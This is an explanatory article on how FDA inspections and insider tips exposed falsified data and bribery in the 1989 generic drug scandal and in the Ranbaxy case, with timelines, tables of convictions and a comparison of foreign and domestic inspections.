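# How FDA inspections exposed falsified data in the 1989 generic drug scandal and at Ranbaxy

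## What a generic drug maker must prove, and the two cases in outline

A generic drug is a copy of a brand-name medicine, with the same active ingredient, that another company may sell once the brand's patents no longer block it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which copies pharmacies may sell. It relies largely on test results, production records, and measurements of how well the drug keeps, all of which the copy's maker has produced or paid for. Twice FDA discovered that makers had falsified this evidence on a large scale. In 1989 its inspectors found that generic companies had won approvals with false production records and with test samples that were not their own product. Some FDA reviewers had also taken bribes. From 2006 inspectors found false shelf-life data at Ranbaxy Laboratories, then India's largest drug maker, which pleaded guilty to federal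 charges in 2013. In both cases FDA had approved applications containing data that its reviewers could do little to check from their desks.

### The application

Until the 1980s, a company that wanted to copy a brand-name drug had no clear route to approval. Congress created one in 1984 with the Hatch-Waxman Act, which introduced the abbreviated new drug application (ANDA) that every generic maker now files. The application is "abbreviated" because, according to FDA's *Abbreviated New Drug Application (ANDA)*, a generic maker generally need not repeat the animal studies and clinical trials that the brand's maker used to show that the drug is safe and works.

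According to FDA's *ANDA Submissions* (2019), the applicant must still show that the copy is bioequivalent to the brand and matches it in active ingredient, dosage form, strength, route of administration, approved uses and (with some exceptions) labelling. The applicant must also supply enough information to ensure the product's identity, strength, quality and purity. Patents and exclusivity periods aside, FDA has to approve the application unless the evidence on these points falls short. A complete and convincing file therefore leaves the agency little room to refuse, which makes the file's truthfulness more important. The application relies mostly on a bioequivalence study, the records of exhibit batches, and stability data.

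The bioequivalence study takes the place of the clinical trials. Volunteers, usually healthy ones, take the copy and the brand-name drug, and a laboratory measures how much of each reaches the bloodstream and how fast. If the two agree closely enough, FDA infers that the copy will work as the brand does. The applicant may run the study itself or hire a contract laboratory, and either way it chooses the laboratory and pays for the work. The journalist Eban (2013) writes in *Dirty medicine* that after the scandal of the 1980s FDA required an independent company to do this testing. That seems too strong, since FDA's *Retention of Bioavailability and Bioequivalence Testing Samples* (1993) expressly covers makers that test in-house.

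Reviewers receive a full report of the study, including its analytical and statistical methods, so they can redo the arithmetic and judge whether the method suits the drug. But they cannot see what the volunteers swallowed. If an applicant gave the volunteers the brand-name drug twice and recorded one dose as the copy, a statistician would find no error in the report. Reviewers ordinarily have no tablet to analyse either, because the current federal regulation, eCFR's *Content and format of an ANDA*, does not require the applicant to send samples until FDA asks for them. Applicants can also leave out failed studies. FDA's *Requirements for Submission of Bioequivalence Data* (2009) first required them to submit data from all the bioequivalence studies they conduct on a formulation, not just the study they rely on, but reviewers still learn of a failed study only if the applicant discloses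 it.

A generic drug can pass its tests in volunteers even if the factory cannot make it in quantity. In an oral history for FDA (2001), the retired investigator James Ritz recalled products that firms had made in small development batches but could not make at production scale because the tablets fell apart in the press. Applicants must therefore make an exhibit batch, a production batch whose records and test results support the application and which is large enough to show whether commercial manufacture is likely to work. For tablets and capsules, FDA's *ANDAs* (2014), a guidance on stability testing, recommends three batches. Two should each be at least 10 percent of the planned production batch or 100,000 units, whichever is greater, and the third should be at least a quarter of that size. A firm that plans to press two million tablets at a time would therefore make two batches of at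 least 200,000 and one of at least 50,000.

Those figures apply to applications from June 2014 onward. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported at the time that they replaced a 1995 guidance. Eban dates the requirement for three large exhibit batches much earlier, to the aftermath of the 1980s scandal. FDA's exact requirements in 2004 are therefore less certain than the purpose of the batches, which has stayed the same.

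For every batch, the maker must keep a batch record, which is a signed, step-by-step account of how workers made it. eCFR's *Batch production and control records* requires the record to include a checked, dated and signed copy of the master instructions and documentation that workers completed each significant step, including the date and the equipment they used. FDA now expects the application to include the completed records of all three batches. A reviewer can check that the quantities add up, that the dates run in order and that the process matches the one the firm proposes for commercial production. However, the documents alone do not show whether the person who signed for a step was in the building that day, or whether the firm keeps a second, more accurate set of records elsewhere.

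Stability testing establishes shelf life. The maker stores samples from the batches at set temperature and humidity, takes some out at set months, and measures how much active ingredient remains and what impurities have formed. One set sits in conditions close to ordinary storage (long-term testing) and another in harsher conditions that speed up decay (accelerated testing). Under the 2014 guidance an applicant files with six months of each and adds further long-term results, up to twelve months, while FDA reviews the application. If the results are satisfactory, FDA grants a shelf life of twice the long-term data available at approval, up to a ceiling of two years:

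shelf life in months = the smaller of 2*t* and 24,

where *t* is the number of months of long-term data. The date on the bottle is thus partly an extrapolation, and below the ceiling every month of invented data buys two months of shelf life.

The reviewer mostly sees a table of test results by month. The firm keeps most of the raw data behind it (the original readings, printouts and files). A former official of FDA's generics office, writing for the regulatory consultancy Lachman Consultants, recalled that firms used to fax stability results within hours of a request, and that nobody in the office could work out how they managed it. It turned out that some firms were making the numbers up, and he noted that a fax didn't show when the figures had just been written.

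### Dependence on truthful data

Eban reports that Gary Buehler, who ran FDA's generic drugs office for ten years, said in December 2009, "We depend on that information to be truthful." He added that the approval system needed ethical behaviour from the applicant and that without it "the whole house of cards will fall down."

Eban calls this an honor system, which describes the desk review well enough, but criminal penalties and inspections back up that review. A company official must sign a statement that the application is true and accurate. A false statement to the government is a crime, and Ritz named it as a common charge in the prosecutions he worked on. Under the 1993 rule, FDA may refuse or withdraw approval if a firm bars inspectors from the facilities or records behind a bioequivalence study. The same rule requires whoever runs the study to keep enough of the tested batches for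 FDA to repeat all the standard release tests five times. FDA wrote that it wanted these samples partly to investigate possible fraud more fully. Until inspectors arrive, FDA still relies on trust, so a good deal can depend on how soon they come and what they ask to see.

### The reward for being first

Generic makers have strong reasons to hurry, one of which comes from the Hatch-Waxman Act. An applicant that does not want to wait for a brand's patent to expire can certify that the patent is invalid or unenforceable, or that the copy will not infringe it. This invites a lawsuit, and if the patent's owner sues within 45 days of receiving notice, FDA must normally withhold final approval for 30 months, unless a court rules sooner or changes the period. To encourage applicants to take this risk, the law makes the first to file a substantially complete application with such a challenge eligible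 for 180 days of exclusive generic sales, according to FDA's *small business assistance 180 day generic drug exclusivity*. *The Law of 180-Day Exclusivity* (Lietzan and Post, 2016) explains that FDA could not approve a later applicant's challenge on the same drug during that period. Congress has since amended the details.

Eban writes that a generic sells for up to 80 percent of the brand's price during the six protected months, and for about 5 percent once other makers enter. Ranbaxy sold $600 million worth of its copy of the cholesterol drug Lipitor in its first six months. By Eban's account, company executives used to camp in FDA's parking lot to file first.

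Ritz described another advantage of being first, which needs no patent challenge. He said the first copy to win approval takes most of the generic market, and a rival that follows even a month later can win only small parts of it. He was speaking from memory and gave no market shares, but his point helps explain why some firms in the 1980s paid FDA reviewers to move their applications up the queue.

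Exclusivity goes to the first company to file a substantially complete application, so an applicant needs finished data early. It also needs a review without awkward questions, because the first company to gain approval has an advantage in market share. Honest data take time to produce, including six months for stability testing. The industry asked whether a firm could file with three months of data if a patent was about to expire and send the rest later, and FDA said no in its 2014 guidance. Former Ranbaxy employees told Eban that the company saved time by sometimes testing small development batches, which were cheaper and easier to control, and presenting them to FDA as much larger exhibit batches.

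### Inspections and their vocabulary

Inspectors judge a plant against good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally binding rules on how firms make, test and document drugs. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) has GMP sections on stability testing, reserve samples, batch records, laboratory records and complaint files, so a firm must already have any of these that an inspector asks for.

A routine inspection is a periodic check of a plant that FDA has no reason to suspect. FDA conducts a for-cause inspection when it has a specific reason for suspicion, such as a tip or an odd result. In a pre-approval inspection, FDA checks whether a plant can make the drug as the application describes and whether the submitted data are real. Investigators ordinarily collect retained samples during this inspection.

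At the end of an inspection, the inspectors hand the firm a Form 483, a list of what they observed. If FDA concludes that the firm is in violation, it may formally notify the firm in a warning letter.

### The generic drug scandal, 1987 to 1992

The dates of the early steps come mostly from the recollections of Ritz and the former official at Lachman Consultants, and some are approximate.

- **Late 1987:** Some generic makers notice that certain competitors are getting faster reviews and approvals. They complain to FDA, which will not investigate without proof.
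- **About 1988:** A representative of Mylan, one of the large generic companies, brings FDA allegations about a reviewer. When little happens, the complainants turn to Congress, and the Inspector General of FDA's parent department opens a criminal investigation.
- **1989:** FDA's commissioner, Frank Young, orders intensive inspections of the thirty leading generic makers. Federal prosecutors in Baltimore form a task force to pursue fraud in drug applications.
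- **November 8, 1990:** FDA issues an interim rule on retained samples, effective the same day.
- **1991:** FDA adopts the Application Integrity Policy (AIP), under which it suspends scientific review of a firm's applications until the firm's data prove valid.
- **1992:** Congress passes the Generic Drug Enforcement Act, which lets FDA bar people and companies with convictions for crimes connected with drug approval.

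### Ranbaxy, 2004 to 2013

The dates of the formal actions come from FDA's *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma*, and those of the two inspections and the 2007 search from Eban.

- **December 2004:** FDA inspects Ranbaxy's plant at Paonta Sahib in northern India and finds nothing seriously wrong.
- **February 20, 2006:** Inspectors return for five days, this time with information from a former employee. They find that the plant routinely discards raw data and that its stability testing is in disorder.
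- **June 15, 2006:** FDA sends a warning letter about Paonta Sahib and declines to consider new applications for drugs from the site until the company shows that it has corrected the faults.
- **February 14, 2007:** Federal agents search Ranbaxy's American headquarters in Princeton, New Jersey.
- **September 16, 2008:** FDA issues two more warning letters and an import alert, an instruction under which officers can stop listed products at the border without testing them. It covers 30 drugs from Paonta Sahib and a second Indian plant, Dewas.
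- **February 25, 2009:** FDA applies the AIP to Paonta Sahib.
- **January 25, 2012:** The Justice Department files a consent decree, a court order to which Ranbaxy has agreed. It bars the company from selling drugs from several of its Indian plants in the United States until it can verify their quality.
- **May 13, 2013:** Ranbaxy pleads guilty to seven federal criminal counts, among them making false statements to the government, and agrees to pay $500 million.

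## Deciding which firms to inspect

FDA cannot inspect every drug plant every year, so it has to choose where to go. In 2009, regulators inspected 40 percent of domestic plants and 11 percent of foreign ones, according to a Government Accountability Office report that Eban cites. In both the generic drug scandal and the Ranbaxy case, FDA eventually chose based on information from industry insiders. Mylan, a competitor, provided it in the 1980s, and Dinesh Thakur, a former Ranbaxy employee, did so in 2005, though both had difficulty getting FDA to act.

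### Mylan's complaint

Mylan complained about delays in FDA review, not about false data. Pink Sheet's *Mylan Diazepam Approval Was Delayed by FDA*, a trade newsletter's report of a congressional hearing in May 1989, lists five applications that the company believed FDA reviewers had deliberately held up. One was for clonidine, a blood-pressure drug, which Mylan filed in November 1984. By the company's account, the chemistry review was nearly complete when the division gave the application to a second reviewer, who started again. When she recommended approval, her branch chief, Charles Chang, left the file on a shelf for two months and then passed it to a third reviewer, who also started again. The FDA approved the drug in June 1987, 31 months after Mylan filed the application. Another chemist took about nine months to review Mylan's combination of clonidine with a second drug. By then four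 competitors had approval for plain clonidine.

Some of Mylan's other complaints had more innocent explanations. FDA seems to have held back Mylan's version of the sedative diazepam for a month so that three companies could receive approval on the same day, which let the health secretary publicise the savings from generics. Mylan also said that the division had favoured a newcomer, Able Laboratories, and that Able's plant did not meet GMP. FDA found no problems when it inspected Able in 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Only 2 of 12 Generic Drug Makers Found Free of Problems*, although the firm made only one generic drug. An official who received the complaint in 1986 could reasonably have wondered whether it described corruption or just a badly run office.

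Mylan first took its concerns to Marvin Seife, who directed the generic drugs division. Its chairman, Roy McKnight, testified that Seife refused to intervene and grew more hostile over time. In March 1987 a former FDA chemist told Mylan that other firms were paying for quick reviews and that reviewers were obstructing Mylan on purpose. The company then hired private detectives, who obtained photographs and documents suggesting that Chang was receiving valuable gifts from generic drug makers.

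A Mylan representative also went to the FDA investigators who handled staff misconduct. One of them, Ritz, recalled in his oral history for FDA that he and his colleagues asked to interview the representative, but their director said he would conduct the interview himself, and they never learned the outcome.

In June 1988 Mylan took its evidence to Representative John Dingell, who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee and its subcommittee on oversight and investigations. His inquiry prompted criminal investigations by the Inspector General and a federal grand jury in Baltimore. Commissioner Young later said on television that investigators had kept FDA out and that the agency learned many of the specifics from Dingell's subcommittee, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Com Young Is Fighting Public Perception of Weak Agency*. That may well be true of Young himself, but by Ritz's account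 someone at the agency had heard the allegation before Congress did.

### How Chang steered applications

The division was supposed to review applications in the order they arrived, but a branch chief chose the chemist for each one, and some chemists worked much faster than others. Pink Sheet's *Former FDAer Chang Says Favoritism Was "Common" in Generic Drug Division* reports that Chang, in a sworn affidavit to Dingell's subcommittee, described using these assignments to influence the order of approvals. He gave the applications he wanted to slow down to "picky" reviewers and the others to fast ones. Staff could also take an application out of turn or leave it in a desk drawer. McKnight testified that Chang also told his reviewers to lose Mylan's files and invent reasons for delay.

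A branch chief could do all this without altering a document or approving a drug that failed its tests, so the finished file looked normal. The Inspector General's staff found that the division had no internal procedures for reviewing applications and did not require reviewers to record their meetings with companies. Once FDA approved a drug, the division shredded the working copies of the reviews. Investigators therefore had little evidence to show that reviewers had demanded more of one company than of another.

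Chang said he had sometimes tried to help smaller companies because larger ones already had friends in the division. His affidavit did not discuss the criminal case, which involved gifts from companies with applications to file. American Therapeutics, a generic drug maker in New York State, bought him furniture and a computer and paid for a trip to Hong Kong. The founder of another firm admitted paying him $30,000, according to Pink Sheet's *My-K Labs' founder Kun Chae Bae*. American Therapeutics received its clonidine approval about 13 months before Mylan did. The reported charges do not connect the gifts to that approval, but the two companies' experience fits the pattern Mylan alleged.

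Companies may have bought lighter reviews as well as faster ones. In August 1989 the Inspector General reported that, because the FDA lacked standard procedures, one firm's application could get a minimal review while a competitor's got an exhaustive one, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDA's Generic-Drug Reviews Criticized*. A company that had invented some of its data would have had good reason to prefer the minimal review.

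FDA had an earlier chance to deal with the problem. Around 1980 Ritz's office looked into allegations about the division, including Chang and Seife, and found what he called too cozy a relationship with the industry. He said the agency "just kind of glossed over it." Pink Sheet's *FDA Generic Drugs Division probe* confirms that five of the division's staff were investigated in 1980, though at least two of them had no connection with the later inquiry. Chang and Seife were still in charge of reviews when Mylan began to complain. Even after the scandal, an HHS OIG audit, *Follow-Up Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Generic Drug Approval Process*, found that the way FDA assigned applications to reviewers still made favouritism possible.

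### The charges against FDA staff

Prosecutors eventually charged five members of the division. FDA described two of the convictions in orders that banned the former reviewers from working for drug applicants: *David J. Brancato; Denial of Hearing and Final Debarment Order* (1994) and *Walter S. Kletch; Denial of Hearing; Final Debarment Order* (1994). The Pink Sheet newsletter covered the other three court cases in short items such as *Former FDAer pleads guilty* and *Marvin Seife*.

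| Official | Conduct | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles Chang, chemistry branch chief | Accepted gifts and travel from American Therapeutics | Pleaded guilty in May 1989 to two counts of interstate travel in aid of racketeering; one year of work release, probation and a $10,000 fine | Pink Sheet, Pink Sheet |
| Walter Kletch, review chemist | Accepted two $500 gift certificates from the president of a firm whose applications he reviewed | Pleaded guilty to receiving an unlawful gratuity; sentenced in September 1989 | FDA |
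| David Brancato, review chemist | Accepted about $4,300 from Par Pharmaceutical and its subsidiary Quad while reviewing their applications | Pleaded guilty to receiving unlawful gratuities; sentenced in January 1990 | FDA |
| Jan Sturm, consumer safety officer | Accepted $20,000 from American Therapeutics' president for speeding up an application and $10,000 for information on drugs coming off patent | Pleaded guilty in March 1990 to receiving an illegal gratuity; 60 days of work release and a $5,000 fine | Pink Sheet, Pink Sheet |
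| Marvin Seife, division director | Denied under oath that he had accepted meals from industry | A jury convicted him of two counts of perjury in October 1990; ten-month sentence | Pink Sheet, Pink Sheet |

Seife was convicted of lying about meals, a much less serious offense than selling approvals. Kletch later argued that his gift certificates came from a friend and had not affected his work. FDA answered that his guilty plea had already established that he took them because of his official duties.

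The payments were far smaller than what an early approval could earn. Mylan estimated that it lost $10 million on the painkiller ibuprofen alone when it reached the market sixth after expecting to be first. Dingell said in July 1989 that the inquiry had implicated seven of the division's 30 chemists and information officers, according to Pink Sheet's *Generic Drug Probe Includes Two More FDAers Being Investigated by US Attorney*. Other reviewers refused bribes. Ritz knew one who found an envelope containing $20,000 that a company man had left on his desk. The reviewer reported it at once and was still shaken years later.

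### From bribery to false data

Mylan's evidence pointed to companies that were paying reviewers. It did not show that their test results were false, but those companies turned out to be good places to look for falsified data. Par and Quad pleaded guilty to paying three FDA employees. The Los Angeles Times' *Probe Reveals Illegal Manufacturing of Generics, Lawmakers Say* reports that Dingell and the subcommittee's senior Republican then accused the two companies of switching drug samples, changing formulas after submitting them and destroying records that FDA had requested. FDA's first list of suspect firms to inspect, drawn up in 1989, included several that investigators had already implicated in bribery or fraud. One plausible reason for the overlap is that companies whose applications would fail a careful review have the most to gain from avoiding one.

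FDA's ordinary inspection schedule had been a poorer guide to which firms needed inspecting. Pink Sheet reported consultants' findings that, in fiscal years 1987 to 1990, FDA inspected the generic makers Mylan 16 times, Barr Laboratories 12, Cord nine and Danbury eight. Danbury had the most deficiencies per visit but received the fewest visits. Four firms are too few to prove much, and frequent visits may themselves reduce deficiencies.

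Mylan and Barr, the two firms at the top of the count, had both complained about FDA and suspected retaliation. An inspector arrived at Barr's main plant the afternoon the company testified to Congress. FDA halted the inspection after Dingell objected, according to Pink Sheet's *Superpharm Bio Sample Switch Alleged*. The consultants did not believe that FDA had chosen its targets out of revenge, but they thought it had done little to dispel that impression. A company that fears extra inspections if it complains may keep quiet about its competitors, and FDA then loses one of its better sources.

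### Ranbaxy's internal review

Ranbaxy's own staff carried out the first thorough check of the company's data. In August 2004, two months after joining as head of research and development, Rajinder Kumar learned that the World Health Organization (WHO) had found identical results for different patients at Vimta, a laboratory that tested Ranbaxy's HIV drugs. A fellow executive told him that the problems extended well beyond Vimta. Kumar asked Thakur, an American-trained engineer who managed the company's research information, to put aside his other work and find out how widespread they were.

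Thakur assigned each of his project managers a part of the world. They compared the company's manufacturing data with what it had told regulators there, and they interviewed its scientists. Within ten days they had found enough for Kumar to send the chief executive a four-page report. In Brazil, where regulators had approved 163 Ranbaxy products since 2000, the team found that the company had fully and accurately tested only eight. Elsewhere it had submitted results from different products or from other countries, and in some markets it had made up the data.

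Late in 2004 Kumar presented the findings to five members of the board's scientific committee. According to his slides, more than 200 products in more than 40 countries had "elements of data that were fabricated to support business needs." He proposed to withdraw the affected drugs, repeat the suspect tests and tell regulators about every case of switched data. Kumar told Eban that he had no support from management or the board, and he resigned within two days.

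The figure of 200 products is strong evidence because it comes from an internal document written for people who had strong reasons to dispute it. But it counts any product with some fabricated data, so Ranbaxy did not necessarily invent the whole file for each. Most of the countries that Eban lists had weaker regulation than the United States, and a company official told Thakur that Ranbaxy took its greatest liberties where it was least likely to get caught. The official, who has since left the company, disputes Thakur's account and says that management ordered the review because it did not know of the misconduct.

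Outsiders saw only a small part of this. In November 2004 Ranbaxy withdrew its seven Vimta-tested HIV drugs from WHO's approved list and promised to retest them. Some AIDS campaigners praised the company for dealing firmly with a bad contractor. WHO restored Ranbaxy's HIV drugs to the list in August 2005.

### Thakur's approach to FDA

Thakur had left Ranbaxy by then. On August 15, 2005, he opened an email account under a false name and wrote to senior regulators in the United States, Britain and Brazil and at WHO. He posed as a Ranbaxy scientist, wrote in deliberately broken English, and claimed that the company was forcing him to falsify data. Nobody replied. He then wrote to FDA's commissioner, Lester Crawford, alleging that the company was selling untested and ineffective medicine.

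This time Thakur got an answer from Edwin Rivera-Martinez, who ran investigations and pre-approval compliance in FDA's drug centre. Rivera-Martinez asked for a conference call. Thakur had hoped to alert regulators without getting further involved, but he agreed. Ten days after the call, FDA announced that it had approved a Ranbaxy HIV medicine for children. Thakur asked how it could do so given the information he had supplied. Rivera-Martinez replied that the approval predated Thakur's first contact and that only proof of fraud could reverse it.

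FDA had taken the informant seriously. In October 2005 Rivera-Martinez's division asked the agency's field investigators for high-priority inspections of Dewas, Paonta Sahib and a site that made raw ingredients. It advised them to collect documents on the same day they requested them, because the informant had said that the firm fabricated papers overnight.

Meanwhile, FDA kept approving Ranbaxy's drugs. It approved six in about nine months after Thakur first contacted the agency, and of the 30 drugs it stopped at the border in 2008, it had approved 11 after that contact. FDA could inspect a firm because of an allegation, but it did not think an allegation was enough to refuse an application.

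### Do inspectors find fraud only when told where to look?

The best evidence that inside information helps inspectors comes from Ranbaxy's Paonta Sahib plant. It passed inspection in December 2004, when inspectors had no such information, but failed in February 2006, when they had Thakur's. Eban concludes that this time they knew where to look. They found discarded raw data, patient complaints that had not been investigated, and stability-testing chambers holding samples nobody could identify, even though Ranbaxy had known for almost three months that they were coming.

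The 2004 and 2006 inspections are hard to compare because the plant changed between them. In 2005 Ranbaxy was moving its production for the United States, along with HIV drugs for an American aid programme, from Dewas to Paonta Sahib. Eban writes that executives hoped to leave the fraudulent history at Dewas behind and start submitting honest data from the newer plant. The move brought Paonta Sahib a good deal of new work. Some of the disorder the inspectors found in 2006 may have come with that work, in which case the 2004 team could not have found it.

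Some evidence suggests that the earlier team missed something. When Ranbaxy pleaded guilty, it admitted that consultants had told it of GMP violations in audits of Paonta Sahib and Dewas in 2003 and 2005, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty*. That account does not match each warning to a plant, so it does not show that Paonta Sahib was in violation in December 2004. Ranbaxy also admitted to selling adulterated batches from Paonta Sahib, but they date from 2005 and 2006, which fits either explanation.

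Eban also does not give the length or purpose of the 2004 visit. Inspectors checking whether a plant can make one drug may never open the stability records of another. The 2006 team also knew that FDA suspected the firm of fraud, and that alone may have made it more persistent, regardless of what Thakur had told the agency about particular records. His tip probably helped a great deal, but two visits are not enough to tell how much its contents, the suspicion it raised and the move each contributed.

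In its 1989 sweep, FDA first inspected about a dozen firms that it suspected, and found problems at ten of the first twelve. It then inspected 20 more that it did not suspect. One of them, Quantum, had misrepresented data in three applications, according to Pink Sheet. In November, FDA Commissioner Frank Young told Congress that at least seven of the 20 leading generic firms showed signs of fraud or serious manufacturing flaws, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Report on Generic Drug Firms Finds Fraud but No 'Poison Pills'*.

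Two things weaken this counterexample. First, Quantum was a more likely suspect than the official description implies, since Ritz recalled that one of its founders had taught Chang at college and remained close to him. Second, "problems" covers much more than fraud. In the early 1990s FDA was finding serious GMP deficiencies in about one in three pre-approval inspections, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Pre-Approval Inspections Result in 62% "Turndown" Rate*, and most of those need not have involved false data. The rate also varies over time. RAPS reported that from 2011 to 2013 only 6 to 7 percent of firms had to take action after such an inspection.

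Inspectors caught Quantum without a tip about the company, but they had been instructed to test whether the records were genuine. Daniel Michels, an FDA compliance official, said that they inspected the 20 unsuspected firms as intensively as the suspected ones, and that they checked the authenticity of the records behind the approvals as well as manufacturing practice. WHO's discovery at Vimta is a similar case, as Eban mentions no informant. The claim that inspectors need an informant to find fraud therefore seems too strong. They can find it if they set out to look for it, though a tip is one of the main reasons they do so. How much they miss on ordinary visits is unknown, because undiscovered fraud can't be counted.

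### What made the tips usable

Thakur's first emails made an accusation but included little that anyone could check. He later named plants and described methods, which FDA could turn into instructions for inspectors. Similarly, Mylan's complaints about slow reviews got nowhere, but photographs and documents concerning one named official led to a congressional inquiry. The case against Seife also began with a detail that could be checked. According to Medtech Insight, a former drug company executive wrote to Dingell about a particular lunch. Seife denied the lunch under oath, and ten people from the industry then testified that they had eaten with him.

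It also mattered who received the information. Mylan first took its complaint about an FDA division to that division's head. A tip about a regulator's own staff needs to reach someone outside their chain of command, which in 1988 meant Congress. Thakur's allegation was about a company, so FDA had less reason to protect anyone, but it still acted only when his letter reached a manager whose job was to investigate.

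Because Thakur stayed in touch with FDA, he could report what had changed. In January 2006, a month before the inspection, he told the agency that, according to former colleagues, senior managers had settled in at both plants and were producing documents that inspectors might request. An anonymous letter sent the previous August could not have included this. FDA's agents could also ask him for more information. One agent warned him that if even half of what he had told them were true, it would bring down the whole company, and said she did not want to lose the case on a technicality.

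Informants may have motives of their own. Mylan was losing sales to the firms it accused, and Thakur had left Ranbaxy on bad terms. In both cases, inspectors and prosecutors could check the central allegation against records and witnesses, so they did not have to rely on the accuser's good faith.

Thakur suffered for his part. Three months after Kumar's presentation to the board, internal auditors arrived in Thakur's department and stayed for ten weeks. The company then accused him of viewing pornography at work. He denied it, said that the company's computer staff had planted the evidence, and resigned in April 2005. He had no steady work that summer, and he feared for his family's safety, so he hired a round-the-clock guard for his house. He had no lawyer until 2007.

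With a lawyer, he could sue under the False Claims Act, which lets a private citizen bring a case on the government's behalf and receive a share of the money recovered. When Ranbaxy settled in May 2013, nearly eight years after his first email, he received about $48.6 million, or 21 percent of the federal government's $231.8 million share of the civil settlement. He told Eban that until he found a lawyer, he "had no idea what a whistleblower was." If that is true, the prospect of money cannot explain why he first wrote to FDA.

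## Advance notice and staged records

FDA told Ranbaxy when to expect its inspectors almost three months before they reached Paonta Sahib in February 2006. The agency routinely gave foreign plants this kind of notice, and it did so here even though Thakur had told it where to look and warned it about overnight forgery. A firm can use the time to gather files and make sure the right people are at work, but a dishonest firm can also use it to write the records it should have been keeping all along.

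### What a firm can do with a warning

A missing procedure is probably the easiest record to supply. Inspectors compare what a plant does with its own standard operating procedures, so a plant that never wrote one has an obvious gap to fill. According to Eban, Thakur's team heard that Ranbaxy officials had once forged a procedure on how the company stored patient data. They backdated it and left it overnight in a "steam room" to make the paper look old. The story is second-hand, but if it is true, the forgery took about a day. A firm could therefore do the same during a five-day inspection, which is why FDA advises its inspectors to collect papers the same day. Three months' notice gives a firm time to forge many documents, and to do it more carefully.

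Ranbaxy managers were apparently quick to offer staged records. Kathy Spreen, an executive in the American office, asked the global manufacturing director for documents showing that the company had made an acne gel under GMP. He offered her an "impressive looking" certificate, which she took as an offer to forge one. When she asked other colleagues for the data behind some test results, they gave her excuses for weeks and never sent it.

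Notice also gives a firm time to remove evidence. Removal can be harder to detect than forgery because it leaves inspectors with nothing to examine. Carnegie Corporation's *How the Generic Drugs We Take May Not Be What They Seem* (2020), a review of Eban's later book *Bottle of Lies*, cites her sources as saying that senior executives would arrive at a Ranbaxy plant days or weeks before an inspection, dispose of unapproved ingredients and hide evidence that the company had changed its formulas. Thakur's second-hand report of managers settling in at the plants in January 2006 fits this pattern.

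Employees who get rid of records during an inspection run a greater risk of being caught than those who have a few weeks' notice to do it beforehand. *Bottle of Lies* opens at a plant belonging to another Indian company, Wockhardt, where an FDA investigator met a man hurrying down a hallway with a garbage bag full of crumpled paper. The man ran, threw the bag on a rubbish pile and disappeared. The investigator retrieved it and found incriminating documents inside.

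In January 2005 the manager of Ranbaxy's HIV project wrote in an email, copied to the chief executive, that "the last thing we want" was another inspection at Dewas before the company had fixed its process and validation problems.

### Why the 2006 inspection still worked

Despite the notice, the inspectors still found discarded data and unidentified stability samples at Paonta Sahib. Part of the reason is that a stability result is much harder to stage than a procedure, which is a single document. A convincing twelve-month result needs a sample that somebody put in the chamber on a certain day, a logbook entry for that day, an instrument reading from the day of the test, and a batch record showing that the plant had already made the tablets. These records must agree with one another, so a forger who changes one may have to change several others. They must also match the table in the application,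 which the firm cannot quietly change because FDA already holds it.

Ranbaxy's staff had run into this problem a year earlier. When a colleague pressed for data to support an application to sell an antibiotic in Spain, a company scientist replied that he could not send them because the data in the archives and the data already filed were "Differing Entirely". Writing another document would not have resolved the discrepancy, and no single archive could have matched everything the company had told regulators, because it had reused results across countries.

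It is even harder to make the drugs themselves match false records, because falsifying a record doesn't change how fast a drug degrades. FDA took samples of Sotret, Ranbaxy's copy of the acne drug Accutane, and found that they broke down long before their expiry date. Ranbaxy at first blamed the agency's test method, but in its 2013 plea it admitted that Sotret was among the adulterated drugs it had sold.

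Poor preparation must also explain some of what the inspectors found. Ranbaxy could have cleared the unidentified samples out of the chambers in much less than three months. It also left in place a written procedure that approved discarding data. When FDA objected, the company replied that it now understood "the negative connotation that these words may have conveyed." The reply was self-serving, but managers tidying the files may have read the procedure and kept it because they saw nothing wrong with it.

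The inspection therefore shows that a firm can fail even with plenty of warning. It does not show how much Ranbaxy hid, and a better organised company might have passed.

### Foreign and domestic inspections

The FDA's treatment of Ranbaxy was typical of how it treated foreign plants. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has repeatedly compared foreign and domestic inspections since 1998. Denigan-Macauley's *Drug Safety* (2019), testimony by GAO's director for health care, covers its findings up to 2018, and GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) gives later figures.

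| | Foreign plants | Domestic plants | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice, as of 2019 | Generally 12 weeks from US-based investigators; 0 to 5 days from those living in China or India | Almost always none | Denigan-Macauley |
| Length, as of 2013 | Sometimes less than a week | Up to six weeks | Eban |
| Visits by one investigator alone, fiscal years 2012 to 2018 | 77 percent | 66 percent | Denigan-Macauley |
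| Inspections per 100 plants, fiscal year 2023 | 22 | 22 | Calculated from GAO |

The frequency of foreign inspections has changed the most. GAO estimated in its 2008 report that FDA was inspecting 8 percent of the foreign plants subject to inspection, then 11 percent in 2010 and 21 percent in 2016. The early figures are rough because FDA's records were so poor in 2008 that the agency did not know how many such plants existed. At the time, the law required FDA to inspect domestic plants every two years but set no schedule for foreign ones. Only 13 percent of foreign inspections were purely routine checks on drugs already on sale, compared with 85 percent of domestic inspections. FDA mostly inspected foreign plants because a firm had an application pending, so a foreign manufacturer could often guess that a visit was likely before FDA wrote to announce it.

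In 2012 Congress replaced the two-year rule with a schedule based on risk for both domestic and foreign plants. By fiscal year 2023 FDA was inspecting the two groups about equally often, largely because domestic inspections had fallen from 1,184 in fiscal year 2012 to 444. Foreign inspections barely changed, going from 625 to 621. Foreign inspection rates also varied widely by country. In 2023 FDA carried out about 36 inspections for every 100 plants in India and 18 for every 100 in China.

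The length of an inspection matters because a firm that lacks genuine records can try to stall until the investigators leave. In 2019, FDA's specialist foreign investigators made six three-week trips a year and inspected two or three plants back to back on each trip. Eight of the 12 told GAO that they had little room to extend an inspection, and one said that only something really bad would justify a longer trip. Investigators in the United States usually have one inspection scheduled at a time and can stay longer when they find something odd.

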